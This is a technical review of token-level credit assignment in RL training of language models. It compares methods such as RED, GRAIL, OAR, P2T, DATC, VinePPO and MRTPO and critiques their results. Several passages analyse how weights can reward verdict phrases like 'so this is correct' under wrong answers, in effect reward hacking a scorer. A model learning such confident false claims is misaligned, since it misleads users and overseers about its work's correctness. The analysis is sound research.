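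With a group mean of 0.5, A gets $0.2\times0.5=0.10$ and B gets $0.9\times0.4=0.36$, so training again favours B. With a mean of 0.95, A gets +0.01 and B gets −0.045, so training favours A. The preference switches at a mean of about 0.87. If every response in the group ended in A or B, the mean would be between 0.9 and 1, and training would correct the error. On a hard question, where many responses fail, the mean can stay below 0.87 for a long time.

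Attention Based Credit depends on the zero point of the reward in the same way. Chan and colleagues use three reward models, two of them trained on human preferences, which determine only the differences between scores. Subtracting an arbitrary constant from every score would leave those preferences unchanged, but it can change which ending training favours. Subtracting 1, for example, would lower the last token's credit from 0.20 to 0 for A and from 0.81 to −0.09 for B, so training would favour A instead of B.

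Weights can also reinforce a token that makes no difference to the reward. Suppose an answer checker gives 1 for the right price of the jacket and 0 for a wrong one, and half of the group's answers are right. A model that has reached the right price, 100, can end with "so this is correct", which has a weight of 3, or with a plain sentence, which has a weight of 1. The checker ignores both endings, but the verdict gets +1.5 and the plain sentence gets +0.5. If the model has reached a wrong price, such as 96, they get −1.5 and −0.5.

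Giving extra weight to the word "correct" may not be all bad. A model that can tell good working from bad would learn to write it only after good working. If the model can't tell, the increases and decreases in the word's probability roughly cancel over the group. The problem is serious when the scorer accepts "correct" under a wrong answer. The failed response may then get a positive advantage, and the weight increases the reward for the false claim.

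### When the bias vanishes or stays small

The bias vanishes if a token's weight depends only on the text before that token. The weight then changes how much the model learns at each position, but it can't favour one candidate token over another. The model's uncertainty before it chooses a token is one such weight.

*ARCA* (2026) notes that if the weights use only quantities available at sampling time, such as log-probabilities or entropy, training remains on-policy, meaning that the model still learns from its own current output. Weights based on the chosen token's log-probability can still be biased, because they depend on which token the model chose. Rescaling the weights to sum to one over the response causes a similar problem, because each weight then depends on later tokens.

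Importance scores violate the condition almost by definition, since a scorer computes them from the finished response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* for a related method, which weights each position by how much the rest of the response and its outcome change the model's predictions there. They state that the baseline need not cancel and that the method optimises a "weighted surrogate" instead of the original objective. The biased method still achieved overall accuracy comparable to GRPO's, with one training run for each setting.

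*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) analyses the same algebra for a different kind of weight, which corrects for differences between the model that wrote the responses and the one in training. Capping these weights adds an extra term that the group mean doesn't remove. The paper's remedy is score centring, which subtracts, at each position, the average weighted update over all the tokens the model could have written.

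Applying centring to importance weights would remove the spurious update for endings that make no difference. If A and B were the only possible endings and the weights were positive, centring would always favour the better one, but a much worse third ending can still let B grow faster than A for a while. Centring is hard to use in practice because it needs a weight for every possible token, and an importance score exists only for the token the model wrote.

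A simpler safeguard is to keep the weights close to equal. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, give the weights in each response a mean of 1, penalise departures from equality and restrict every weight to the range from $1/\lambda$ to $\lambda$, so one weight can be at most $\lambda^2$ times another. If two tokens both have positive advantages, weighting can reverse their order only if the larger advantage is less than $\lambda^2$ times the smaller.

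If the group mean is 0.5, the advantages of A and B are 0.5 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.25. The weights can reverse their order with $\lambda=1.2$ but not with $\lambda=1.1$. Bounds therefore preserve large differences in quality much better than small ones.

Mixing in the uniform advantage works similarly. If the weights count for a tenth and equal credit for the rest, the bias is a tenth as large. So is any benefit from the weights, which makes the right mixture a question for experiments. (The section "What happened when models were trained on gradient-based token credit" reports some.)

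### A bad passage in a good response

Attention weights are never negative, so even if they were unbiased, every token in a response with a positive reward would get a positive reward, including the tokens in a false statement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to matter less because a response with good and bad parts should have a reward near zero. That may help a little, but zero has no fixed meaning for a reward model trained on preferences, and one bad sentence in an excellent response may barely lower the score.

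Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving the jacket problem. It writes that it will add 20% to 80, and its chance falls to 10%. It then notices the mistake, divides by 0.8 and gets the right answer. *CreditFilter* (2026) uses such changes in expected reward as the credit for each token. The mistake gets −0.4 and the correction gets +0.9, which add up to the total gain of 0.5. Multiplying a positive advantage by a positive weight can make the mistake's credit very small, but not negative. A method that gives more weight to the most influential passages might even reinforce the mistake strongly.

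Training on many responses helps somewhat, because a fault such as adding 20% to 80 will also appear in responses that fail, where it gets negative credit. It helps less with faults that rarely affect the outcome. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a well-rewarded response may contain stock phrases, formatting and unsupported explanations alongside a well-founded answer. Its method gives these less of the positive credit but still reinforces them.

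Conversely, a sound step with a high weight gets more of the blame in a failed response. The method in that paper therefore uses its weights only for positive advantages and penalises every token in a bad response equally. *TIDE* (2026) also treats the two cases differently, because it gives more weight to exploratory tokens, and doing the same in failed responses would punish the model for exploring. Hu and colleagues' scores reverse direction with the advantage, so the most harmful tokens in a bad response get the most blame, but a harmful token in a good response still gets some reinforcement.

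Adding a token score to the advantage instead of multiplying by it removes this limit. *VETTA* (2026) subtracts the response's average token score from each token score, then adds the result to the shared advantage. If the advantage is +1 and three tokens have centred scores of −1.5, 0.5 and 1, they receive −0.5, 1.5 and 2. The average is still +1, but training now suppresses the first token. *VETTA* computes its token scores from estimates of expected reward and cautions that the scores don't identify the effect of replacing a token. With unsigned scores such as attention, the same formula would penalise tokens for receiving less attention than average, so the decision to divide by 0.8 could receive negative credit because "correct" receives more attention.

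## What happened when models were trained on gradient-based token credit

The examples in the last section show that token weights can push training towards the wrong word, but not how often this happens. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on token credit from a reward model, a judge or the model's own gradients. Nearly all report clear gains over giving every token equal credit. Some of these gains disappear when another group runs the comparison, and hardly anyone has measured which words received the credit.

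### The case for crediting "Yes"

RED needs no gradients, but later gradient methods use it as a rival. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, read off the reward model's score after every token and credit each token with the change:

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$.

An early version of the paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, gives the example of a model asked whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse. The response opens with "Yes" and then repeats the claim as a full sentence. Of the total reward of 0.80, "Yes" receives 0.40 and no other token receives more than 0.10. These numbers are probably illustrative, because they add up to exactly 0.80, whereas the formula would give 0.80 minus the score of the question alone. The paper calls "Yes" the most crucial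 token and objects that standard training gives it a reward of zero.

This is the best argument I know of in this literature for crediting a verdict word, and it works because the word comes first.

A model that starts with "No" will usually go on to deny the claim, so the first word largely determines whether the response is right. Choosing "Yes" therefore changes the expected reward a lot, while adding "so this is correct" after the price of the jacket does not. The paper's explanation is instead that "Yes" matters most to the reward model's evaluation, but that could be just as true of a closing "correct".

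RED also avoids the bias of Attention Based Credit. The rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to $R(x,y)-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$, and the subtracted score depends only on earlier text. If PPO's estimate of future reward were perfect, each token's average update would be the same as if the whole reward came at the end, and "Yes" would keep no bonus. In practice the estimate is imperfect, so how RED divides the reward affects training. RED also relies on scores for partial responses such as "Yes, Walter", which may not be sensible because a reward model learns to score complete responses.

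Li, Li and colleagues trained three models to answer questions. GPT-4 then compared the responses with those of the same model before reinforcement learning:

| Model | Reward with PPO | Reward with RED | GPT-4 wins minus losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins minus losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

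The reward rose for every model, but GPT-4's preference improved substantially only for the oldest. The early version also reports a questionnaire in which 20 participants chose RED's answers 42.0% of the time and PPO's 23.5%.

Neither version compares RED with equal shares. Li, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards while keeping their total fixed, and RED still beat a single reward at the end. This suggests that RED tolerates random errors, which average out over many responses, but the test doesn't cover a constant preference for verdict words, which would not average out.

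### Rewards from a judge's gradients

Grad2Reward, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from the log-probability of the judge's verdict $z$ and uses gradient times input:

$$b_t=\nabla_{e_t}\log p(z)\cdot e_t,\qquad r_t=r\cdot\mathrm{softmax}_t(b/\tau)$$

It then adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the response and compares the sums across the whole group:

$$G_{i,t}=\sum_{k\ge t}r_{i,k},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\frac{G_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}(G)}{\mathrm{std}(G)}$$

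The mean and standard deviation cover every token of every response.

This second step changes training whatever the importance scores are. Suppose every response in a group has ten tokens and a reward of 1, split equally among the tokens. GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero, because all the responses have the same reward. With this method, the sums fall from 1.0 at the first token to 0.1 at the last, so the first token gets an advantage of +1.57 and the last gets −1.57.

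The position of a verdict word also affects how credit is spread. Suppose "correct" receives 82% of the reward and the other nine tokens receive 2% each, and each token's share is added to the shares of all later tokens. If "correct" comes last, the sums fall only from 1.00 at the first token to 0.82 at the last. In a group that also contains failed responses, this gives the tokens nearly equal credit. If "correct" comes first, it has a sum of 1.00 and no other token has more than 0.18.

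Zhang and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. A larger model graded the results. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, including two versions that replace gradient times input with an unsigned gradient norm:

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
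| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Gradient times input | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

The full method beat GRPO on all four datasets, by 1.9 to 5.0 points, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.2 to 5.4 points. The paper also concludes that both gradient norms bring notable improvements, but in its comparison of the three scores, the row labelled "Vanilla-GRPO" mistakenly repeats the scores of the untrained model. Compared with the GRPO scores from the main results, both norms do better on two datasets and worse on the other two.

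The signed score still did better than the norms overall, but sign may not be the only reason. The L1 norm, for example, sums the absolute values of the gradient's components, so it is usually much larger than the L2 norm. At the same temperature, this makes the softmax concentrate the reward on fewer tokens.

Using a much larger judge in training made little difference. With a 30-billion-parameter judge instead of the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself, the HealthBench score rose from 44.5 to 45.9, and the other three scores changed by less than a point. Perhaps the small judge already finds the right words, or perhaps the exact words matter less than how the method adds up rewards. Splitting the reward equally and summing it the same way would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

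### Weights from the model's own answer

GRAIL and OAR use the model being trained to measure how strongly its final answer depends on each earlier token, so they need no separate scorer.

Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, start from the loss on the answer tokens, $L_{\text{ans}}$, and compute an unsigned score:

$$s_t=\lVert\nabla_{e_t}L_{\text{ans}}\odot e_t\rVert$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication component by component. The method standardises the logarithm of each score within the response, which gives $z_t$. The shared advantage is then multiplied by the token's weight, $w_t=1+0.5z_t$, limited to between 0.5 and 5.

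With this target, the gradient may mostly reflect copying, the problem described in "When a text states its own answer". Pala and colleagues also had to correct some weights by hand. The marker that opens the boxed answer can score highly just because it is next to the answer, so they give it a neutral weight of 1. They also give a weight of 1 to tokens after the answer, which can't influence it and would otherwise score almost zero. They give the maximum weight of 5 to the answer tokens, which often score low.

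The last correction favours the verdict far more than the saliency scores do. A reasoning token three standard deviations above the average gets a weight of only 2.5, and would need to be eight above to reach 5. In a response that ends with 96, the final "96" therefore gets much more of the blame than the decision to add 20% to 80.

GRAIL improved average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for all five models tested, by 3.6 points on average. The size of the gain depends on which responses receive the weights:

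| Responses with weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Correct responses only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| Wrong responses only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| All responses | 58.15 | 58.79 |

The headline results for both models apply the weights only to wrong responses. With weights on all responses, the 8B model's gain falls from 4.3 points to 1.1. The headline results come from the same benchmarks that showed which variant was best, so they are probably inflated.

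AIME has an outsized effect on these averages. It has only 30 problems, and the model answered each three times. Ten more correct answers out of 90 account for 1.9 points of the 8B model's 4.3-point gain. Pala and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test compares scores across models and benchmarks. They trained each model with a single random seed, so the test can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

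The experiments lack a control that keeps the hand corrections but gives all the reasoning tokens equal weights. There is some indirect evidence that the reasoning weights matter and that bad ones can do harm. When Pala and colleagues kept the corrections but computed the gradients near the end of the network instead of at the input, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 53.4%, which is below GRPO's.

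The weights also peak in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. Pala and colleagues attribute this to position, since every later token can attend to the opening, and the closing words come right before the answer. Both get large gradients regardless of their content. The middle of the reasoning gets more weight in wrong responses than in correct ones, and Pala and colleagues suggest the extra weight may mark the errors. An average over positions can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether the extra weight falls on the faulty steps.

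OAR makes the same kind of measurement in two ways. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, first replace one token at a time with padding and measure how far the model's distribution over final answers moves:

$$I_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P\,\Vert\,P^{(t)}\right)$$

$P$ is the original distribution, and $P^{(t)}$ is the distribution after replacing token $t$. This version, OAR-P, is slow. The faster version, OAR-G, adds random noise to all the embeddings and applies gradient times input to the resulting change. Without noise, the change and its gradient are both zero, so the scores depend on which noise the method draws. Both versions lower the weights of low-scoring tokens, raise those of high-scoring tokens and keep the average weight at 1.

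Li, Kang and colleagues include a control with random weights, as well as one with weights based on entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. The numbers are averages over maths benchmarks:

| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 |

Random weights brought no benefit, so uneven credit alone doesn't explain the gains. Entropy weights, which use no information about the answer, recovered half of OAR-P's gain on the first model and about a quarter on the second.

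Pala and colleagues also tested OAR-G. On Qwen3-4B it beat GRPO by 2.2 points, but on Qwen3-8B it scored 55.75%, about 2 points below GRPO. They suggest that the noise makes OAR-G unreliable on long reasoning. They compare OAR-G with GRAIL's best variant, but GRAIL with weights on all responses still beats it, by 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B and 3.0 on Qwen3-8B.

### Dividing the reward for a reasoning step

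P2T, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds a process reward model to GRPO. If step $s$ has a reward of $R_s$ and token $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the importance within the step, the token's advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_i=A+R_s\,(1+\eta\,w_i)$$

with $\eta=0.5$ by default. The gain over GRPO could come from the process reward or from the way P2T divides it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wu and colleagues separate the two. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 48.0% with GRPO, 50.6% when every token received its step's reward in full, and 53.8% with the importance weights. The process reward therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 5.8 points and the weights for 3.2.

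This is the most useful control in any of these papers for judging equal credit, and it favours saliency. But the change that produced the 3.2 points is small. In a step of 50 tokens, the full step rewards add up to $50R_s$, and the importance weights add $0.5R_s$ to that, or 1%. Even a token with half of the step's importance gets $1.25R_s$. Wu and colleagues average over eight answers per problem, which reduces the noise in testing but does not measure variation between training runs. They also ran this control for only one model, and not for LLaMA3.2-3B, which had the largest average gain (9.4 points).

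The choice of baseline for the importance scores mattered a lot. Only the null token, which stands in for a removed token, differs between these runs:

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding | 53.8 |
| Average of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| All zeros | 51.4 |
| Marker that ends a chat turn | 50.3 |
| No importance weights | 50.6 |

An all-zero baseline turns the score into gradient times input, which Grad2Reward uses, and removes most of the benefit. Using the end-of-turn marker as the baseline removes all of it. Wu and colleagues argue that this marker doesn't represent missing content because it is closely tied to whether a response is complete, which the reward model evaluates.

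Unsigned weights did better than signed ones here, at 53.8% against 52.6%, whereas Grad2Reward's signed score beat its unsigned norms. The comparisons differ because Wu and colleagues use the sign to add or subtract reward within a step, while Zhang and colleagues use it to decide which tokens get a larger positive share. Neither result settles whether token credit should use signs.

The strength of the weights affected accuracy less than the baseline did. Accuracy stayed between 53.2% and 53.8% as $\eta$ rose from 0.25 to 1. No run used shuffled weights.

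### The comparison with shuffled weights

DATC compares each token with the alternatives the model could have written. Hu and colleagues work with the logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes the probabilities of its next token. Let $g_t$ be the direction in which changing the logits would raise the reward fastest, and let $k_t$ be the direction that makes the chosen token more likely. The token's score and its new advantage are

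$$d_t=g_t\cdot k_t,\qquad \tilde A_t=A\,T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d/\tau)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A token gets more weight when reinforcing or suppressing it, whichever the advantage calls for, should raise the reward.

This makes a difference for routine verdict phrases. Suppose the model had only two candidates at some point. It wrote the first with probability $p$, and the reward model's gradient suggests that this choice is better by $\Delta$. Leaving out the scaling by the group's standard deviation, the formula gives

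$$d_t=2p(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

At $p=0.5$ the score is $0.25\Delta$. At $p=0.99$ it is about $0.0002\Delta$, more than a thousand times smaller. If the model is almost certain to write "so this is correct", the phrase scores close to zero even when the reward model is very sensitive to it. A verdict word can still score highly if the model gave it a moderate probability.

Hu and colleagues trained two model families on general instructions and measured AlpacaEval win rates, or how often a language model judge prefers a model's responses to reference responses. DATC raised the rate from 37.4% to 49.6% for the base version of Qwen3-14B, and from 21.6% to 27.1% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the rate rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs. The paper gives no standard deviations for GRPO.

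The comparison with other methods uses the base Qwen model. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder questions:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 |
| DATC with direction removed | 1.53 | 1.23 |

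The shuffled run kept the same weights within each response but assigned them to random positions. It did 17 points worse than DATC on AlpacaEval, which is strong evidence that the positions matter. It also did nearly 5 points worse than GRPO, so uneven weights seem to do harm that a method must outweigh before it can help. DATC allowed weights between 1/4 and 4. Narrowing that range to 1/2 to 2 lowered the win rate to 41.5%, and widening it to 1/8 to 8 lowered the win rate to 46.0%.

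Shuffling doesn't show why the positions matter. The factor $p(1-p)^2$ favours tokens the model was uncertain about, and entropy weights alone improved results somewhat in the OAR experiments. A run that kept this factor but dropped the reward model's gradient would show how much the reward model contributes.

The collapse without direction is weaker evidence against unsigned scores than it looks, because the variant differs from the usual unsigned methods. It replaces $d_t$ with the product of the lengths of $g_t$ and $k_t$, which is never negative, and still multiplies it by the signed advantage. Tokens with large values therefore get heavy weights in good responses and light weights in bad ones. Suppose such a token appears once in a response with an advantage of +1, where its weight is 4, and once in a response with an advantage of −1, where its weight is 1/4. Its weighted advantages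 add up to +3.75, whereas under equal credit they would cancel.

Tokens with small values, including words the model was almost certain to write, get the opposite treatment. The variant thus tends to suppress predictable words and reinforce uncertain ones, regardless of quality, which probably explains why the model ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. GRAIL and P2T give influential tokens more weight in both good and bad responses, so this result isn't evidence against them.

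### Why the results conflict

Three of these methods did better in their own papers than in at least one comparison by a rival group:

| Method | In its own paper | In a rival's paper |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Reward of 3.48, against 1.46 for PPO | AlpacaEval: 13.2, against 37.4 for GRPO |
| OAR-G | Maths: 53.2, against 51.3 for GRPO | Maths: 57.4 against 55.2 (4B), 55.8 against 57.7 (8B) |
| P2T | Maths: 53.8, against 48.0 for GRPO | AlpacaEval: 36.4, against 37.4 for GRPO |

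Attention Based Credit also scored below PPO when Li, Li and colleagues tested it on question answering. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method and have little reason to work as hard on a competitor's, so both columns may be biased in opposite directions.

The set-ups also differ. Hu and colleagues work with a reward model that scores whole responses, so P2T apparently loses the process reward that supplied nearly half of its gain in the maths experiment. RED was designed mainly for PPO, which, unlike GRPO, has a learned estimate that can absorb the score of the text so far. In Li, Li and colleagues' tests with RLOO, which also lacks a learned estimate, RED's gains were smaller. On a safety dataset, it lowered the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0% while raising the helpfulness reward.

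The runs suggest that well-placed weights can beat equal credit. The best evidence comes from the shuffled weights and P2T's equal-credit control. The runs don't show that a method that wins on one model or task will win on another, and nobody has yet tested all of these methods under the same conditions with repeated training runs.

### Which words received the credit

Li, Kang and colleagues ran the best check of where credit went. On 500 responses, they compared OAR's scores with a direct test of each token in a correct solution. A token counted as decisive if the answer became wrong when they replaced it with the model's second most likely token and had the model write the rest again. Both versions of OAR ranked more of the decisive tokens near the top than entropy did.

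That supports the claim that OAR finds important choices. But the measure is recall, the share of decisive tokens that a method finds, so a method can score well while also giving high weights to verdict words and formatting. Replacing a digit of the final answer would also make the answer wrong, so giving a high weight to the answer itself may count as a success.

Hu and colleagues show the weights for four excerpts. In a worse-than-average response, the model names the search engine without enough evidence, and "Google" gets a high weight, so the blame falls on content. In a better response, the model corrects "the Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", but the very high weight falls on "accurately" in the phrase introducing the correction. Hu and colleagues present this as credit for more precise terminology. However, "accurately" only signals that the next words are better, and a model could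 just as easily write it before a mistake.

Sample responses provide weak additional evidence. Asked about the first king of Belgium, the model trained with PPO denied that Belgium has a king. The model trained with RED correctly named Leopold I but falsely added that he led the Allied forces in the Hundred Days' Campaign of 1815. Zhang and colleagues show a response about malaria drugs that grew from four numbered points in the baseline to seven with Grad2Reward. They call the seven-point version accurate, but it states that chloroquine doesn't work against one of the two main parasites and later that it works against most strains. Both examples are consistent with training that rewards a correct main answer or a thorough-looking layout more than the details, but they are also ordinary mistakes for small models.

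None of these papers reports what share of the credit went to verdict words, or whether trained models write them more often after wrong answers. Higher maths scores don't answer either question, because an answer checker penalises a wrong answer however confidently the response ends. For open-ended responses, most of the tests rely on language model judges, which may favour the same phrases as the scorer used in training. The strongest evidence against such a shared bias is Hu and colleagues' human evaluation, in which seven people compared anonymous responses to 120 prompts. DATC won on 78 prompts, GRPO on 20, P2T on 18 and RED on 4.

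## Ways of assigning credit that do not hold the verdict fixed

Most of the methods so far test one word while the rest of the response, including any closing "correct", stays fixed. In the toy scorer, a fact was worth 0.043 when tested this way and 0.805 when the verdict could change with it. Some newer methods are meant to include this effect on the verdict. They have the model write the rest of the response again, or they give it extra information and check which of its own words it would now predict differently.

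### Writing the rest again

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, stop a response after each reasoning step, have the model write $K$ new continuations $\eta_k$, and average their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the question plus the response so far. A step's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it.

Suppose a model solves the jacket problem half the time. If dividing by 0.8 nearly always leads to the right price, the decision to divide gets a credit of about +0.5, and the decision to add 20% to 80 gets about −0.5. By the time the model writes "so this is correct" under a price of 100, nearly every continuation ends with that price, so the phrase gets almost no credit. Under a price of 96, if the model would otherwise have gone back and fixed its mistake in a tenth of the continuations, the phrase removes that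 chance and gets −0.1. The opening "Yes" in the Mickey Mouse example, however, would keep its credit.

This works because an answer checker ignores the closing phrase. Suppose the toy scorer supplies the reward instead, and the model has all three facts right but writes "correct" only half the time. The average score is 0.553 before the closing word and 0.924 with it, so the word is credited with +0.371. Resampling assigns credit to the working when the verdict depends on it, but it can't fix a scorer that overvalues the verdict.

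Kazemnejad and colleagues also give every token in a step the same credit, to save computation. If "so this is correct" is in the same step as the division, it gets the same credit as the division.

The main drawback is the number of samples. With eight responses of 20 steps each and nine continuations per step, one question needs 1,440 extra continuations. Nine samples still leave a standard error of about 17 percentage points on a 50% chance of success. The estimates are unbiased for any $K$, so the errors tend to average out over training. But doubling the length of the responses roughly quadruples the computation, since there are twice as many places to restart and the continuations are twice as long.

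Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition maths. Each iteration of their method was generally slower than with PPO, but the method needed as little as a third of the time to match the best accuracy of the others they tested. They also found that PPO's learned estimate of future reward, which takes less computation than sampling, was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps.

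Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. Resampling measures which choices could have gone differently, so it gives little credit to routine steps, even essential ones. For example, once a model has chosen to divide 80 by 0.8, it will almost certainly get 100, so the calculation gets little credit even though the answer depends on it.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies resampling to single sentences in the output of reasoning models. It finds that sentences organising the reasoning matter more than low-level calculations, with similar patterns in two models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying attention. Many of the sentences that certain attention heads return to much later are plans or self-checks that add no facts or calculations.

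A sentence such as "Wait, let me check that" could therefore earn a lot of credit, even though it looks like a stock phrase, if it leads the model to find its mistake and so determines the quality of the response. Resampling can distinguish it from "so this is correct" because only the first sentence changes the response's expected score.

### Showing the model the answer

An approach that needs less compute is to keep the response and change the prompt. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, train models on several rewards at once, such as whether a database query has the right format, whether it runs and whether it returns the right result. A program computes each reward from information such as a reference query or an error message.

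Their method, MRTPO, runs the model over its own response twice for each reward. One prompt contains the information behind all the rewards, and the other leaves out the information for the reward in question. At each position $t$, the method compares the model's two next-token distributions, $p_t$ and $p'_t$, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common:

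$$q_t=\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(p_t\,\Vert\,p'_t)/\ln 2},\qquad w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average distance over the response, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The method multiplies each reward's advantage by that reward's weights, then adds the results for each token.

In one example, a query reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. Most of the penalty for failing to run falls on that name and the selected columns, while the credit for good formatting falls on the format tags. This matches rewards to words much better than equal credit can.

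The method can also penalise an omission, which deletion scores can't do. If a response lacks the quotation marks it should have, the distance is large at its first token, where the opening mark should be. When a user asks for a particular closing phrase, that phrase receives about 40% of the distance for that instruction, though it makes up 4% of the tokens. Heavy credit for stock wording is correct here because the user asked for it.

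With a model of 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on database queries was 73.2%, compared with 71.6% for equal credit. Shuffling the weights within each response lowered it to 71.0%, so the positions of the weights matter, as with DATC. For a 3-billion-parameter model the gain was 1.3 points, but the equal-credit runs varied by more than that. On tool calling, final accuracy was close to that of equal credit, but the smaller model learned the format much faster, using it correctly 97% of the time after ten training steps, compared with 2% for equal credit. Training steps took 10–20% longer, far less than resampling would add.

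*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, but only for the token the model wrote. It divides the token's probability when the prompt includes the right answer by its probability when the prompt does not. This ratio is the token's weight if the response has a positive advantage. If the advantage is negative, the method inverts the ratio, so tokens that the answer makes less likely get more of the blame. It limits the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2.

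The reward alone decides whether a response is reinforced. This matters because models trained only to imitate their own predictions with the answer in view began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in their prompt. Their accuracy peaked within 20 steps and then fell.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on a model that answers questions about images. It averaged 56.2% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO. The main experiments include no comparison with shuffled weights and report no variation between training runs. According to the paper's algorithm and settings, the weights start at half strength and fade out over the first 50 of 200 steps. With that schedule, no token's credit would ever differ from the shared advantage by more than 10%, so a gain of 2.3 points would be surprisingly large. But the final objective as printed doesn't include the fading,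 so it is unclear how strong the weights were.

### Can the answer still dominate?

In both methods, the final answer in a correct response gets very little extra weight, even though the prompts can contain the right answer. Once the model has worked out that 80 divided by 0.8 is 100, it will write "100" whether or not the prompt contains the answer. This is the opposite of the copying problem described in "When a text states its own answer". In tool calling, Zhai and colleagues found that most of the distance for correctness fell on the reasoning used to choose the call. Function names and punctuation in the call received a share of the distance about a fifth as large as their share of the tokens.

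Wrong responses are different. Yang and colleagues derive, under some assumptions, how their ratio relates to the chance of reaching the right answer $r$ for a question $x$:

$$\frac{P(y_t\mid x,r,y_{<t})}{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\frac{P(r\mid x,y_{\le t})}{P(r\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it. Resampling subtracts these two numbers instead, and that changes which token gets the blame. Suppose the model had only two candidates at each point in the jacket problem:

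| Token | Probability without the answer | Probability with the answer | Jensen–Shannon distance | Weight from the limited ratio | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "divide" (right response) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.20 | +0.40 |
| Final "100" (right response) | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.06 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| "add" (wrong response) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Final "96" (wrong response) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.20 | −0.01 |

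Just before the model writes "96", its chance of success is about 1%, so writing "96" can barely lower it. Resampling therefore assigns the blame to the decision to add. The Jensen–Shannon distance is more than twice as large for "96" as for "add", because a model given the answer 100 would be unlikely to write 96. A closing "correct" after the wrong price could get a large distance for the same reason.

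Blaming a false "correct" is probably useful, but blaming "96" is riskier. If the response has just multiplied 80 by 1.2, then 96 is the right product, and blaming it discourages correct arithmetic when the mistake was choosing to multiply. Yang and colleagues use limits that keep the answer from getting more blame than the decision behind it. In their example of a wrong response, the strongest blame falls on both a misread relation, "3x = 28.5", and the resulting answer, "x = 9.5".

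The credit for "divide" also depends on whether the model can predict, before doing the working, that dividing will lead to 100. If it can't, the distance will be small at the decision and grow only later, when the response and the answer visibly disagree. Resampling doesn't require this ability, because it uses the result that each continuation actually reaches.

MRTPO comes closer than most importance scores to meeting the condition for unbiased weights in "How weighting tokens changes what training optimises", because its distance compares whole distributions. Its weights depend on what the model wrote at that point or later only through $\bar q$ and the error messages in some prompts. The ratio in *Self-Distilled RLVR* doesn't meet the condition, but its narrow limits keep the bias small.

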